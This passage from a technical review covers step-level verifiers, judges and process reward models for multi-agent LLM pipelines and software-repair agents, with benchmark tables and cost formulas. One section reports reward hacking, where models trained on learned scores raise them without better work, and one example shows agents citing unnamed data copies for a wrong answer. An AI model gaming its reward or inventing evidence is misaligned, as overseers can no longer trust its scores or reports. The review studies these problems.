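The judge's effect varies with how well the system did without the judge. The table gives each system's average over the three benchmarks, again calculated from the published scores.

| System | Unchecked score | Change with judge, agent level | Change with judge, iteration level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 55.7% | +2.4 | −2.8 |
| DyLAN | 55.3% | +2.6 | +1.7 |
| MaAS | 51.9% | +4.3 | +6.9 |
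| AFlow | 45.6% | +6.5 | +3.9 |
| ADAS | 45.3% | +5.5 | +6.3 |
| MAS-Zero | 27.9% | +7.9 | +4.0 |

At the agent level, the gains grow almost steadily as the unchecked score falls, as expected from the break-even condition for retries. Part of this pattern could be an artefact, because an unchecked score that is low by chance also makes the gain look larger. The number of steps may also matter, since MAS-Zero has by far the longest runs and longer runs give the verifier more opportunities to choose. Six systems are too few to separate these influences.

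A verifier can improve a multi-agent system substantially and still leave it less accurate than a single call to the model it uses. To sort the AIME questions by difficulty, Venkataramani and colleagues gave each one 30 times to GPT-5-mini alone, with a prompt that asked it to reason step by step. On AIME 2024, the single model was right 58.3% of the time. MAS-Zero, which uses the same model in more than 20 steps, solved 37.8% of the questions without a verifier. When a verifier chose the best of three candidates at every step, it solved 47.8% with the judge at the agent level and 51.1% with FARE-20B.

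The main experiment limited MAS-Zero to one iteration, partly to control costs and partly to isolate the agents it designs. With five iterations, checking after each one beat the unchecked system in eight of nine results, compared with four of nine for a single iteration, and raised scores by an average of 8.0 points. With the judge, the score on AIME 2024 reached 58.3%, level with the single model. The outcome reward model raised the GAIA score from 11.9% to 29.5%, the largest gain in the study. These figures suggest that the benefits of repeated checks can accumulate, but they come from only one system, run with a much larger budget.

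### Ranking agent calls or whole iterations

In theory, choosing among candidate steps works much better than choosing among finished runs. Suppose a run has five steps, each candidate step is right 60% of the time, and later steps cannot repair earlier ones. A single run then succeeds with probability 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. If a perfect verifier picks the best of three complete runs, the chance of success rises to 21.6%. If it instead picks the best of three candidates at every step, each step succeeds with probability 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%, and the whole run with probability 71.8%. Both methods use 15 agent calls. Step selection does better because it can combine a good first step from one attempt with a good second step from another.

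The measured difference is much smaller. Across all verifiers, 34 of 54 agent-level results and 33 of 54 iteration-level results were higher than the unchecked system's. The average gain was 1.9 points at the agent level and 0.8 at the iteration level. With the judge alone, the gains were 4.9 and 3.3 points. Real verifiers are far from perfect, and at the agent level each wrong choice affects every later step.

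AFlow provides the closest comparison between step checking and outcome checking. At the agent level, the verifier ranks three versions of each operation. At the iteration level, the published code runs the entire workflow three times. In each run, the system produces two answers, chooses one, checks it with a program, and recalculates if the check fails. The verifier then ranks the three complete records, including the final answers. This best-of-three selection among finished runs is close to an outcome check, except that the verifier can also read the intermediate work. Both methods make roughly the same number of agent calls, so checking at the agent level mainly adds verifier calls, about five per run instead of one.

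| AFlow | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | 65.7% | 59.7% | 11.5% |
| Judge, each agent call | 76.4% | 58.3% | 21.7% |
| Judge, complete runs | 69.4% | 60.4% | 18.6% |
| Outcome reward model, each agent call | 76.2% | 58.3% | 18.1% |
| Outcome reward model, complete runs | 52.7% | 54.2% | 21.6% |
| Process reward model, each agent call | 74.2% | 56.9% | 14.6% |
| Process reward model, complete runs | 61.1% | 50.0% | 13.9% |

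Ranking each call beat ranking complete runs in seven of the nine comparisons, with an average advantage of 5.9 points over all nine. This is the study's best evidence for checking steps. The average advantage shrinks to 2.7 points when the judge does the ranking, so much of the difference comes from how badly the two reward models ranked complete runs on AIME. The study's most striking gain, a doubling of the GAIA score, hardly depended on step checking, since the outcome reward model achieved nearly the same improvement by ranking finished runs.

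Venkataramani and colleagues find that neither agent-level nor iteration-level checks are best overall, but that individual systems clearly do better with one or the other. They report that Debate and MAS-Zero benefit more consistently from iteration-level checks, especially with a judge, while AFlow and ADAS do better with agent-level checks. Their scores support this for AFlow but not for Debate. With a judge, Debate scored 81.1% on AIME 2024 at the agent level and 72.7% at the iteration level, and the gap on AIME 2025 was even wider. MAS-Zero did slightly better at the iteration level on two benchmarks but 14 points worse on the third. ADAS with a judge did slightly better at the iteration level on average, contrary to the reported pattern. Relying on these patterns to decide where to place a check would be unwise without testing it on the system in question.

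### What the judge should read

A verifier can judge a candidate with or without the steps that led up to it. The full transcript contains the evidence needed to spot a contradiction, but it is long and contains a lot of irrelevant material. Venkataramani and colleagues compared four arrangements, all with GPT-5-mini as the judge at the agent level. The scores below are averages over five systems. They leave out debate because the study reports identical scores for it with and without the transcript, and gives no token counts.

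| The judge reads | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GAIA | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Unchecked system) | 64.7% | 54.7% | 16.3% | |
| Only the candidate steps | 73.8% | 64.6% | 20.5% | 1,041 |
| Full transcript and candidates | 72.7% | 58.0% | 21.0% | 3,037 |
| Summary of the transcript, with the candidates summarised too | 72.6% | 61.9% | 18.3% | 568 |
| Summary of the transcript, with the candidates in full | 73.6% | 62.7% | not given | 1,579 |

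The judge did about as well or better when it saw only the candidates, scoring more than six points higher on AIME 2025. The main experiment gave every verifier the full transcript, so the judge's results in mathematics are probably lower than they could have been. Agents working on a competition problem often restate it and restart their reasoning, so a candidate may contain most of what the judge needs. This is less likely in a pipeline where each agent does a different job. A judge that saw only the searcher's figures of 84,000 and 96,000 would know what the user had asked, but not that the plan called for the current population.

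On the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, both kinds of summary beat the full transcript on average. On GAIA, summarising everything scored 2.7 points lower than the full transcript, which Venkataramani and colleagues attribute to lost details. A mathematical argument can still be checked from a summary that keeps the main equations. But whether a web search is correct may depend on a date or the exact page the agent opened, and summaries tend to leave out such details, as the rewritten claims in *The Hallucination Snowball* did.

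The token counts in the table are uncertain because another table in the study gives different figures. Giving the judge the full transcript instead of the candidates alone increased DyLAN's token use by 91% according to the first table and 261% according to the second. Summaries reduced token use for DyLAN and MaAS in one table but increased it by about a quarter in the other. In both tables, the full transcript used the most tokens. If the counts leave out the summariser, which has to read the whole transcript itself, summaries save fewer tokens than reported.

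For mathematics, showing the judge only the candidates is the sensible option that uses the fewest tokens. For search tasks, showing it the full transcript scored half a point higher but used roughly three times as many tokens, and that difference in score is too small to show which option is better.

### Steadier answers, few rescues

Selection can't help when no candidate is right, which happens often on hard questions. If each of three candidates is right 5% of the time, at least one is right in only 14.3% of cases.

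Venkataramani and colleagues called a question easy if the single model solved it in more than 20 of its 30 attempts, medium at 11 to 20, and hard at 10 or fewer. AIME 2024 had 8 hard questions and AIME 2025 had 16. Average gains were small at every level of difficulty, but consistency changed more. Under the best verifier settings, systems solved more questions in all three runs and fewer in only one or two. When a system had failed a question in all three unchecked runs, adding a verifier rarely led it to solve that question in all three.

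Venkataramani and colleagues call these last questions fundamentally unsolvable for the system, which is too strong. A system that solves a question 30% of the time will fail it three times in a row in about a third of cases. Running the system again without a verifier would therefore have produced some of the apparent rescues, and some of the remaining failures may be solvable. The finding about steadiness is also open to question, because the best settings were identified by their scores after the fact.

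With the right settings, a few systems exceeded the pass@3 of their unchecked runs. AFlow did so on AIME 2024 and DyLAN on AIME 2025. Pass@3 is an upper limit only when choosing among finished runs. Agent-level selection can exceed it because three candidates at each of five steps allow 243 paths, and the system may follow one that none of the unchecked runs took.

Selection can't produce the right answer when no candidate contains it, as one of the study's search examples shows. The question asks about an unusual flag in the listings of BASE, an academic search engine run by Bielefeld University Library, and the expected answer is Guatemala. One candidate admitted that it couldn't find the listing. The other two answered Switzerland and cited unnamed copies of the data as evidence. A majority vote would have chosen Switzerland, and a judge that follows the prompt and rewards completeness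 would have had reason to rank the honest candidate last.

Another example is an AIME 2025 problem that asks for the probability that a random set of divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple. There are 15 divisors, so there are 32,768 possible sets. One candidate multiplied two conditions as if they were independent, and its formula gives 55,552 valid sets, more than the total possible. The other two stated correct partial counts but stopped before combining them. The judge solved the problem itself, finding 27,904 valid sets and the correct final answer, 237. It then ranked the clearer of the two incomplete candidates first. The protocol passes on only the winning candidate, so the agents never received the judge's solution.

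## Scoring models trained on multi-agent transcripts

In *MAS-ProVe*, a process reward model trained on the work of single solvers usually made multi-agent systems worse. *MASPRM*, which researchers at the University of British Columbia and Huawei released in October 2025 and later revised, trains its scorer on multi-agent transcripts instead. Nobody has to label the steps, because the scorer learns to score each message from the final answers of the runs that contain it.

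### How a message gets its value

A step here is one agent's message. The scorer receives the question, the messages so far and which agent acts next, because a flawed transcript should score higher if a careful agent is about to read it. For GSM8K and MATH, the researchers used a fixed pipeline in which a reader restates the question, a planner proposes a plan, a solver carries it out and a verifier gives the final answer.

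The system produces training data by running a tree search on questions with known answers. Each branch of the tree is a message, and runs that begin with the same messages share a path. When the search reaches a new point, the next agent writes up to three alternative messages. The run then continues to a final answer, which a program compares with the answer key. Every message on the path receives a reward of +1 if the answer is correct and −1 if it is wrong. A message's value is the average reward of all the runs that passed through it.

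Suppose the searcher in the district example writes two alternative messages after the same plan, and the system completes four runs from each. The correct density is 800.

| Searcher's message | Final answers | Rewards | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 84,000 people, 120 km² | 700, 700, 800, 700 | −1, −1, +1, −1 | −0.5 |
| B: 96,000 people, 120 km² | 800, 800, 80, 800 | +1, +1, −1, +1 | +0.5 |

One run from A succeeded because the writer noticed that the census was old and looked up the new figure. One run from B failed because the calculator misplaced a decimal point. The values correspond to success rates of 25% for A and 75% for B, so the search now favors B, even though nobody labeled 84,000 as out of date. The plan, which all eight runs share, gets a value of 0.

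The search doesn't divide its runs evenly. It follows the message with the highest sum of value and an exploration bonus, which is

4 × √( ln(1 + N) / (1 + n) )

where n is the number of runs through that message and N is the number through all its siblings and itself. If the two averages stayed the same, the next seven runs would go through B before A got another. The researchers ran 40 such simulations per training question.

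Values from so few runs are noisy. If A and B both led to a correct answer exactly half the time, their averages over four independent runs would differ 73% of the time. *Learning Planning-based Reasoning by Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing* (2024), which estimates step values for single models in a similar way, also warns that the estimates depend heavily on the ability of the model that completes the runs. The paper trains a reward model on these estimates, partly to smooth out the noise and partly because simulating every step of every new question would take too much computation.

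Learning from final answers also rewards luck, because a wrong message that happens to lead to the right answer gets the same +1 as a sound one. Lightman and colleagues saw this effect in single-model mathematics, where a scorer trained on outcome labels from their large process reward model was noticeably better than one trained on labels from checking final answers. Tree search reduces the problem by averaging over several continuations, but it can't remove it when agents keep reaching correct answers by the same faulty route.

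The method predates multi-agent scorers. *AgentRM* (2025) uses tree search to turn final rewards into step values for single agents in simulated environments such as online shopping and household tasks. *MASPRM* mainly adds a definition of the state based on the messages between agents and which agent acts next.

### Learning to rank siblings

The first version of the scorer learned to predict the values themselves. The revised version learns only which of two sibling messages has the higher value. For the pair above, the loss is

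−ln σ(s_B − s_A), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and s_A and s_B are the scores that the model gives the two messages. If the model starts by scoring A at 0.3 and B at 0.1, the loss is 0.80. If training moves the scores to −0.2 and 0.6, the loss falls to 0.37. Learning to rank gave better results than learning to predict values on all four of the study's benchmarks, by 0.3 to 9.6 points with a 7-billion-parameter scorer guiding a tree search.

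The researchers kept at most eight pairs per question, or at most 56,800 pairs for the 7,100 training questions from GSM8K. Generating the runs behind those pairs took up to 3.4 million agent calls. The study's budget comparisons exclude these calls because they cover only the compute used to answer test questions.

At test time the system has no answer key, so it uses the scorer's predictions instead. In beam search, the next agent writes five messages for each partial transcript, and the system keeps the one or three highest-scoring. In tree search, the scorer estimates the value of each new message, and the search passes these estimates back along the path as it did the true rewards during training. After ten simulations, the system follows the best-rated message at each level to a final answer.

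### Process scores against outcome scores

The outcome reward model in the comparison is the same size and was trained on the same runs, but only on finished transcripts and whether their answers were correct. It reads the whole transcript, which makes the comparison fairer than in the study's first version, where the outcome model received only the question and the answer. All agents ran on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. Besides the two mathematics benchmarks, the study used two multiple-choice tests, MMLU for general and professional knowledge and LogiQA for logical reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers under tree search.

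| What guides the tree search | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' own word probabilities | 62.5 | 42.5 | 60.5 | 36.5 |
| Outcome scorer, 1.5B | 66.8 | 45.3 | 66.2 | 40.2 |
| Process scorer, 1.5B | 69.8 | 47.3 | 68.8 | 42.2 |
| Outcome scorer, 7B | 68.4 | 46.2 | 67.1 | 41.4 |
| Process scorer, 7B | 82.9 | 51.8 | 75.2 | 45.5 |

The process scorer led by 2.0 to 3.0 points at 1.5 billion parameters and by 4.1 to 14.5 points at 7 billion. The small process scorer also beat the large outcome scorer on every benchmark, though by less than two points. The LogiQA test set has only 651 questions, so a two-point gap there could easily be due to chance.

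When the researchers ran the pipeline five times and took a vote, weighting each answer by its run's score, the 1.5B process scorer did not beat the outcome scorer.

A second set of results shows the same dependence with 7B scorers. The researchers replaced the agents with Llama 3.2 3B but kept the scorers trained on Qwen transcripts.

| Method, with Llama agents | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
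| Vote over five runs, outcome scorer | 68.8 | 47.8 | 63.4 | 42.1 |
| Vote over five runs, process scorer | 69.8 | 48.6 | 66.7 | 43.3 |
| Best of five messages at every step, process scorer | 74.6 | 49.1 | 71.6 | 44.1 |
| Tree search, outcome scorer | 67.3 | 46.9 | 67.7 | 42.1 |
| Tree search, process scorer | 75.3 | 52.1 | 74.9 | 46.1 |

The top three methods all use 20 agent calls per question on the two mathematics benchmarks and 15 on the other two, with almost identical token counts, so checking steps can be compared directly with checking outcomes. Choosing the best message at every step beat the outcome-weighted vote by 5.8 points on GSM8K and 8.2 on MMLU, but by only 1.3 on MATH and 2.0 on LogiQA. The process scorer runs more often, but this adds little computing time, because a scoring call took 0.16 seconds on the researchers' hardware and an agent call took almost 19.

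In mathematics, the outcome scorer did slightly worse in the tree search than in the vote, even though the tree search made over 70% more agent calls. The 14.5-point gap on GSM8K may therefore overstate how far a process scorer would lead an outcome scorer used where it works best.

Not every version of step selection beats a plain vote either. In the study's first version, a 1.5B scorer that predicted values chose the best of five messages at each step and reached 57.1% on GSM8K. An unweighted majority vote over five runs also used 20 agent calls and reached 59.7%. On MATH, step selection scored higher, at 39.7% compared with 36.0% for the vote.

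### Why the use of the scores decides the result

In a tree search, the scorer influences which messages the agents write next. A four-agent pipeline with three alternatives at each point has 120 possible messages, and the search on GSM8K generates about 34 of them. The process scorer rates each message as it appears, so the search can leave a poor branch early. The outcome scorer gives only ten ratings, one per simulation, each after a complete run. In a vote over finished runs, the process scorer loses this advantage because all the candidates already exist.

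Averaging the scores may also hurt results. For the vote, the researchers averaged each run's process scores over all its steps. Suppose one run has scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and −0.8 because the last agent spoiled a promising start. Another has −0.2, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 because later agents repaired a poor start. The averages are 0.225 and 0.20, so the spoiled run gets more weight. An outcome scorer that judged both final transcripts correctly would score the repaired run higher.

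Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores instead of averaging them, which may partly explain why their process reward model did beat an outcome model at ranking finished solutions. They also chose among far more than five solutions, which lets a better scorer make a larger difference.

The ranking loss depends only on the difference between two siblings' scores, so adding the same amount to both leaves it unchanged. The loss therefore doesn't force scores to be comparable between transcripts that began differently. Choosing among five messages from the same agent at the same point requires only sibling comparisons, but a vote over independent runs compares transcripts that share only the question. The study doesn't separate these explanations. Averaging is the easiest to test, since the same scorer could weight each run by its final score alone.

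The scorer also helps in different ways on different benchmarks. On MATH, at least one of the tree search's five top-ranked answers was correct for 60.5% of questions when the 7B process scorer guided the search and 60.6% when the agents' own word probabilities did. On LogiQA, the figures were 52.5% and 52.4%. The search found correct answers about equally often with either guide, so the scorer's gain of about nine points on each benchmark came from ranking them first. On GSM8K, the scorer also raised the share of questions with a correct answer in the top five, from 82.1% to 88.2%. Its top answer was correct 82.9% of the time, slightly more than a perfect selector could have achieved with five independent runs (81.4%), although the tree search used about 34 agent calls instead of 20.

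### What could explain the better result

The scorer in *MASPRM* had several advantages over the reward models in *MAS-ProVe*. It was trained on multi-agent transcripts and on questions from the same benchmark used to test it. The agents it scored had 1.5 billion parameters and made many mistakes, which left more room for improvement than with GPT-5-mini. It also guided a wider search than the one in *MAS-ProVe*, which picked one of three candidates and never returned to the others.

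The 7B scorer was also larger than the agents it guided, so it may have supplied knowledge that they lacked. Increasing the scorer from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters raised the GSM8K result by 13.1 points for the process scorer but only 1.6 for the outcome scorer, so a larger model doesn't guarantee a large gain. However, the outcome scorer had fewer chances for any extra knowledge to affect the result. The most informative missing baseline is the scorer's base model, Qwen2.5-7B, answering the questions by itself. If it did as well as the guided pipeline, a user might do better to replace the agents with it than to supervise them.

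The study does include other single models, but without matching their compute. The guided pipeline scored 82.9% on GSM8K against 80.4% for Mistral 24B, but 45.5% on LogiQA against 56.4%. Some of these baselines look unreliable. Llama 3.1 8B scored 36.2% on GSM8K, well below the smaller Llama 3.2 3B at 54.8%. The evaluation counts an answer it can't parse as wrong, so unexpected formatting may explain the low score. A scorer that learned from the same evaluation could gain some points just by favouring messages that lead to an answer the evaluation can parse.

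The explanation that matters most here, that training on multi-agent transcripts made the difference, remains untested. The necessary experiment would train the same base model on single-solver solutions to the same questions and put it in the same search. The existing results give only indirect evidence:

- **Seeing the other agents' messages helps.** A scorer with access only to the acting agent's view did worse by 2.2 to 5.5 points. In *MAS-ProVe*, by contrast, a prompted judge gained little or nothing from the full transcript, so training may teach a scorer to use it.
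- **The exact pipeline matters less.** A scorer trained on the reader-planner-solver-verifier pipeline scored 81.4% on GSM8K when it guided a pipeline built around critique and revision, and 80.9% with one that compares two independent solutions. It seems to have learned something about the problems themselves, and not just the habits of one set of agents.
- **Familiar agents help on one benchmark.** On GSM8K, the guided Llama agents scored 7.6 points below the guided Qwen agents, although they were better without a scorer. On the other benchmarks, the two differed by less than a point.

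Scorers transfer less well between datasets. The researchers tested transfer between the two mathematics benchmarks and between the two multiple-choice ones. Every transferred scorer did worse than one trained on the target dataset, but 5.3 to 11.1 points better than guidance from the agents' word probabilities. They did not test transfer from mathematics to a different kind of work, such as web research.

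The method also needs training questions with checkable answers. In the district example, someone would have to know that the density is 800, and know the answers to thousands of similar questions. Nearly all the experiments used fixed pipelines in which three or four agents each act once, without tools. In one preliminary test on GSM8K, a judge decided whether extra agents should revise the answer. A newly trained scorer raised that system's accuracy from 51.2% to 84.6%, but agent calls rose from about 6 to 94 per question.

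### Good rankings, overconfident probabilities

A system can choose among messages if their scores put them in the right order, but it needs accurate scores to decide whether to stop, retry or use more compute. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) tested the accuracy of such scores for single models in mathematics. The main scorer was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the process reward model used in *MAS-ProVe*. The study compared its scores for partial solutions with the share of repeated continuations that reached the correct answer, and found that the scores were usually too high.

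The table gives the average gap between predicted and actual success rates, in percentage points, before and after a correction.

| Model solving the problems | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.9 | 9.4 | 23.6 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 9.8 | 8.6 | 35.5 | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 11.0 | 8.6 | 50.8 | 6.9 |

For the last model on AIME, overestimates made up 97% of the squared error. Park and colleagues conclude that overconfidence is worst for weak models and for hard, unfamiliar problems. For the two 7B models, the table clearly supports the point about hard problems. On AIME, though, the strongest of the three solvers has the largest gap.

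Part of the problem is that the scorer's input doesn't show which model will finish the solution, which matters more when agents of different abilities take turns. Including the next agent in the state, as *MASPRM* does, lets a scorer learn these differences.

If a system uses scores to decide how many attempts to make, an overconfident scorer can make it stop too early. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the system needs ln(1 − C)/ln(1 − p) attempts to have a probability C of at least one success. For C = 99%, that is 44 attempts when p is 0.1. If the scorer estimates p at 0.5 when it is really 0.1, the system stops after seven attempts and has only a 52% chance of success.

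The effect was even stronger in the experiments. With raw scores, the system made only about one of a possible 64 attempts per question, so Llama 3.2 1B solved 22.8% of MATH500, compared with 47.6% when it always made all 64. Park and colleagues corrected the scores by retraining the scorer's output layer on repeated continuations, so that it also predicted a cautious lower estimate. The system then solved 46.2% with 64% of the attempts. On AIME, the corrected scores reduced the number of attempts by at most a tenth, because most questions were hard enough to need nearly all of them.

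The same problem would affect a pipeline that sends back every step with a score below a threshold such as 0.5. An overconfident scorer would let many wrong steps through, even if it ranks alternatives well. The revised scorer in *MASPRM* is trained with a ranking loss, so its scores aren't probabilities. The version that predicts values estimates the expected reward, which converts to a success rate, but it guided search less well. A system that needs both good choices and a reliable threshold would have to calibrate the ranking scores separately.

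### Whether learning requires step labels

Scorers like this one assume that final answers contain enough information to judge steps. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie support this assumption in theory in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025). They compare a learner that receives a reward for every step with one that receives only the total for each run. The second learner can fit step rewards whose sums match the totals, then use them as step labels. For example, suppose a pipeline's runs score higher with the newer census figure, whichever calculator follows, and higher with the careful calculator, whichever figure it receives. The learner can then work out both contributions from the totals.

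The bound on the resulting error is proportional to

H^(3/2) × √(C / n)

where H is the number of steps, n is the number of runs, and C measures how poorly the data cover the situations that the improved system will meet. (The full bound also includes a factor for the number of reward functions under consideration.) To keep this bound constant when a pipeline grows from 4 steps to 10, the data must grow about sixteenfold. That is a worst-case guarantee, so the real requirement may be much lower. The important result is that the requirement grows as a power of the length and not exponentially.

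*The Deterministic Horizon*, a 2026 thesis, derives an advantage of n/ln n for step labels, where n here is the number of steps. That means 6.7 times fewer examples for a 20-step chain and 21.7 times fewer for 100 steps. The two results are compatible, because "no harder up to polynomial factors" can still mean many times more data. Which kind of supervision is cheaper depends on the price of a labelled step compared with the price of extra runs.

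Coverage is the weak point of the theory for language-model agents. The proof relies on many runs passing through the same state, so that the data combine different beginnings with different endings. If the state contains the whole transcript, two runs almost never reach the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering individual states then becomes as demanding as covering entire runs, which can be exponentially harder. Tree search partly avoids this by starting several continuations from the same message. This takes more computation, which is why the GSM8K scorer needed up to 3.4 million agent calls.

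### From choosing messages to training agents

Step scores could also serve as rewards for training the agents. The first version of *MASPRM* lists this as future work because reinforcement learning across several agents tends to be unstable when the only reward comes at the end. Among the alternatives it describes, SPA-RL trains a model to divide the final reward among an agent's steps. Other methods ask a central language model to give each agent its share of the credit, which takes a lot of computation in long dialogues.

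What a score measures matters more when training agents than when ranking steps. Jia and colleagues prove that a step's advantage, the value after the step minus the value before it, is a valid reward. In the district example, message B earns 0.5 − 0 = +0.5 and message A earns −0.5. An agent that maximises the sum of these rewards also maximises the chance of a correct final answer. Using the values themselves as rewards can teach the wrong behaviour, because an agent that added nothing after message B would still earn +0.5. When ranking siblings, values and advantages give the same order, because the same earlier value is subtracted from each.

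A larger danger is reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without doing better work. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on a reasoning model, describes the best-known case of a team giving up on process rewards. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, the team tried them early on but dropped them because steps in general reasoning were hard to define, it was hard to tell whether an intermediate step was correct, and a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs repeated retraining. The team trained its first reasoning model with rules that checked the final answer and its format.

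Some of these objections are weaker for multi-agent systems. Messages between agents provide ready-made steps, and a message can be scored by completing runs from it instead of judging whether it is correct. Reward hacking is a more serious obstacle. It is limited when the scorer only ranks a handful of messages from fixed agents, but training the agents on its scores would push them towards whatever it overrates. As the agents changed, their messages would also become less like the transcripts the scorer had learned from. Keeping the scorer accurate would mean repeating the tree search with the new agents, which could take up to millions of calls each time.

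## Checking every action or only selected ones

In a fixed pipeline, a verifier has only a handful of messages to judge. An agent that repairs software may take fifty actions, such as opening a file, editing it or running a test, to complete a single task, and checking them all can take more computation than the task itself. Most studies of such long runs attach a verifier to a single agent and count each action as one step.

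The cost calculations and the weaknesses of the judges should carry over to multi-agent pipelines. The findings about where to check may carry over less well, because a coding agent sees the result of each command and can correct itself at the next step, while an agent in a pipeline often sees only the message it receives.

### Several candidates at every step

*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that an agent must fix. The agent ran on the model MiniMax-M2.7. At each checked step it proposed several actions, and the same model, prompted as a judge, picked the one to execute. The table shows results from the preliminary study. The first row averages three runs over all 500 tasks, and every other row is a single run.

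| What the judge checks | Tasks solved | Steps per task | Steps checked | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.5% | 46.4 | 0% | 1.00× |
| Every step, three candidates | 76.2% | 38.2 | 100% | 2.16× |
| Every step, five candidates | 76.0% | 35.9 | 100% | 2.32× |
| Every fifth step, five candidates | 75.0% | 44.2 | 21% | 1.39× |
| Steps that change the code, five candidates | 76.2% | 45.3 | 9% | 1.35× |
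| Steps that wrap up the task, five candidates | 76.6% | 47.7 | 4% | 1.29× |
| Every step, agent knows of the verifier, three candidates | 70.2% | 30.4 | 99% | 1.40× |
| Every step, agent knows of the verifier, five candidates | 69.2% | 37.1 | 99% | 1.97× |

With five candidates at every step, the agent took 23% fewer steps but solved only two or three more tasks out of 500. The standard deviation between unchecked runs was 1.4 points, or seven tasks, so the ranking of the settings that scored between 75.0% and 76.6% could be due to chance. Zou and colleagues conclude that checks work best when they target the right steps, especially the closing ones, but with one run per setting, this is only a reasonable hypothesis. The settings differ much more clearly in cost, although the figures for the two phase-based rows exclude the separate model that assigned each step to a phase.

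One of their cases suggests why the final steps might matter. In four runs on a bug in astropy, a Python library for astronomy, the agent found the right fix and its test examples passed. The fix had also regenerated a table that the program needs, stored in a second file. Two runs kept the new table and solved the task. The other two restored the old table during cleanup, submitted only the edited source code, and failed. A verifier could have caught this by comparing the submitted files with the ones that had passed the tests.

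The drop of five to six points when the agent knew about the verifier is too large to dismiss as chance. In that setting, the agent called the verifier as a tool and was prompted to propose diverse alternatives. Its work changed most between 10% and 40% of the way through a run, when it would normally move from exploring the code to fixing it. It is unclear whether knowing about the verifier or being asked for alternatives caused the drop, because the experiment introduced both at once. In a pipeline, it would be safer to sample the alternatives separately and leave the agents' prompts unchanged.

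### Why checking every step costs so much

An agent rereads the whole history before each action, so most of its cost is reading. Zou and colleagues give a formula for the effect of checks, along with illustrative prices. Suppose an unchecked run costs 1, of which 0.8 is for reading and 0.2 for writing, and the provider charges a fifth of the normal price for text that it has just processed. If the agent proposes three actions at every step, the two extra ones add 0.32 for reading and 0.40 for writing. The judge must also read the history, which costs 0.80, and it writes twice as much as the agent, which costs another 0.40. If the judge checks a fraction c of the steps and the run becomes shorter by a fraction z, the total is

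(1 − z)(1 + 1.92c)

A run with every step checked therefore costs 2.92 times as much as a plain run of the same length. To break even, the judge would have to shorten runs by 66%, but the largest reduction in the main experiments was 19%. If a small local model does the judging at negligible cost, the added cost falls from 1.92 to 0.72 times the cost of the plain run, and the required reduction falls to 42%. If the judge checks only 5% of steps, the required reduction is 9%, or about 3% with the local model.

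Judging may take less compute in a pipeline where each agent starts from a short message, because the judge has less to read. This saving disappears if the judge receives the full transcript.

### A cheap check that triggers an expensive one

In the main experiment, a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, scores each action the agent proposes from 0 to 1. If the score reaches a threshold, the agent executes the action. If it doesn't, the agent proposes two more actions, the small model scores all three, and the agent executes the best. The small model therefore checks every action, but the method compares alternatives only when the first score is below the threshold.

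To train the small model, the researchers took 500 successful runs by two stronger models and sampled alternative actions at intermediate points. They executed each alternative and recorded the result. Given these results, GPT-5.6 wrote criteria for judging the actions and scored them. The small model learned from 30,000 labelled actions to produce similar judgments without access to the results. In the best version, the small model writes a checklist for the proposed action, then scores the action against it.

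The researchers tested the method on MiniMax-M2.7 and on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose actions were not in the training data. The figures after ± show the spread between repeated runs.

| Method | MiniMax, solved | Cost | DeepSeek, solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 75.5% ± 1.4 | 1.00× | 72.6% ± 0.5 | 1.00× |
| Agent's own model picks among three actions at every step | 75.3% ± 1.9 | 3.35× | 72.7% ± 0.9 | 3.99× |
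| Untrained small model picks among three actions at every step | 76.4% ± 0.7 | 2.26× | 72.5% ± 0.7 | 2.03× |
| Agent's own model picks among three finished runs | 75.9% ± 0.9 | 3.50× | 74.3% ± 0.6 | 4.19× |
| Untrained small model, selected steps | 76.9% ± 1.2 | 1.20× | 73.6% ± 0.4 | 1.17× |
| Trained small model, selected steps | 77.2% ± 0.9 | 1.09× | 74.3% ± 1.0 | 1.13× |

The trained model compared alternatives at fewer than 4% of steps, and each agent solved 1.7 percentage points more of the 500 tasks, or eight to nine tasks. The DeepSeek result is more convincing because the researchers used a single threshold of 0.2 without further tuning. For MiniMax, they had chosen the thresholds on 202 of the same tasks, which can inflate the result.

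On DeepSeek, selective step checking worked only as well as choosing among three finished runs, but it cost less. Its true cost is somewhat higher than the table shows, because the figures leave out the small model, which reads the history at every step.

Some of the gain may still be luck. A simpler trained version, which gives a score without a checklist, compared alternatives at 0.45% of MiniMax's steps, or about once in every five tasks. Agents with this version solved seven more tasks per run than agents without a verifier. If none of that gain were luck, about 106 comparisons would have to have produced a net gain of seven tasks. A control that compares alternatives at the same number of randomly chosen steps would show how much the choice of steps contributes.

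More frequent comparisons made this simpler version worse. On the 202 tuning tasks, the agent solved 68.5% without a verifier, 72.3% when the small model intervened at 0.47% of steps, and 67.2% when it intervened at every step. Zou and colleagues suggest that the training examples were too easy to tell apart. The examples came from models of different ability, and the researchers had removed near-duplicates, whereas a live agent's three proposals may differ only slightly. A model trained on these examples may learn to recognise a bad action but not to choose between similar ones.

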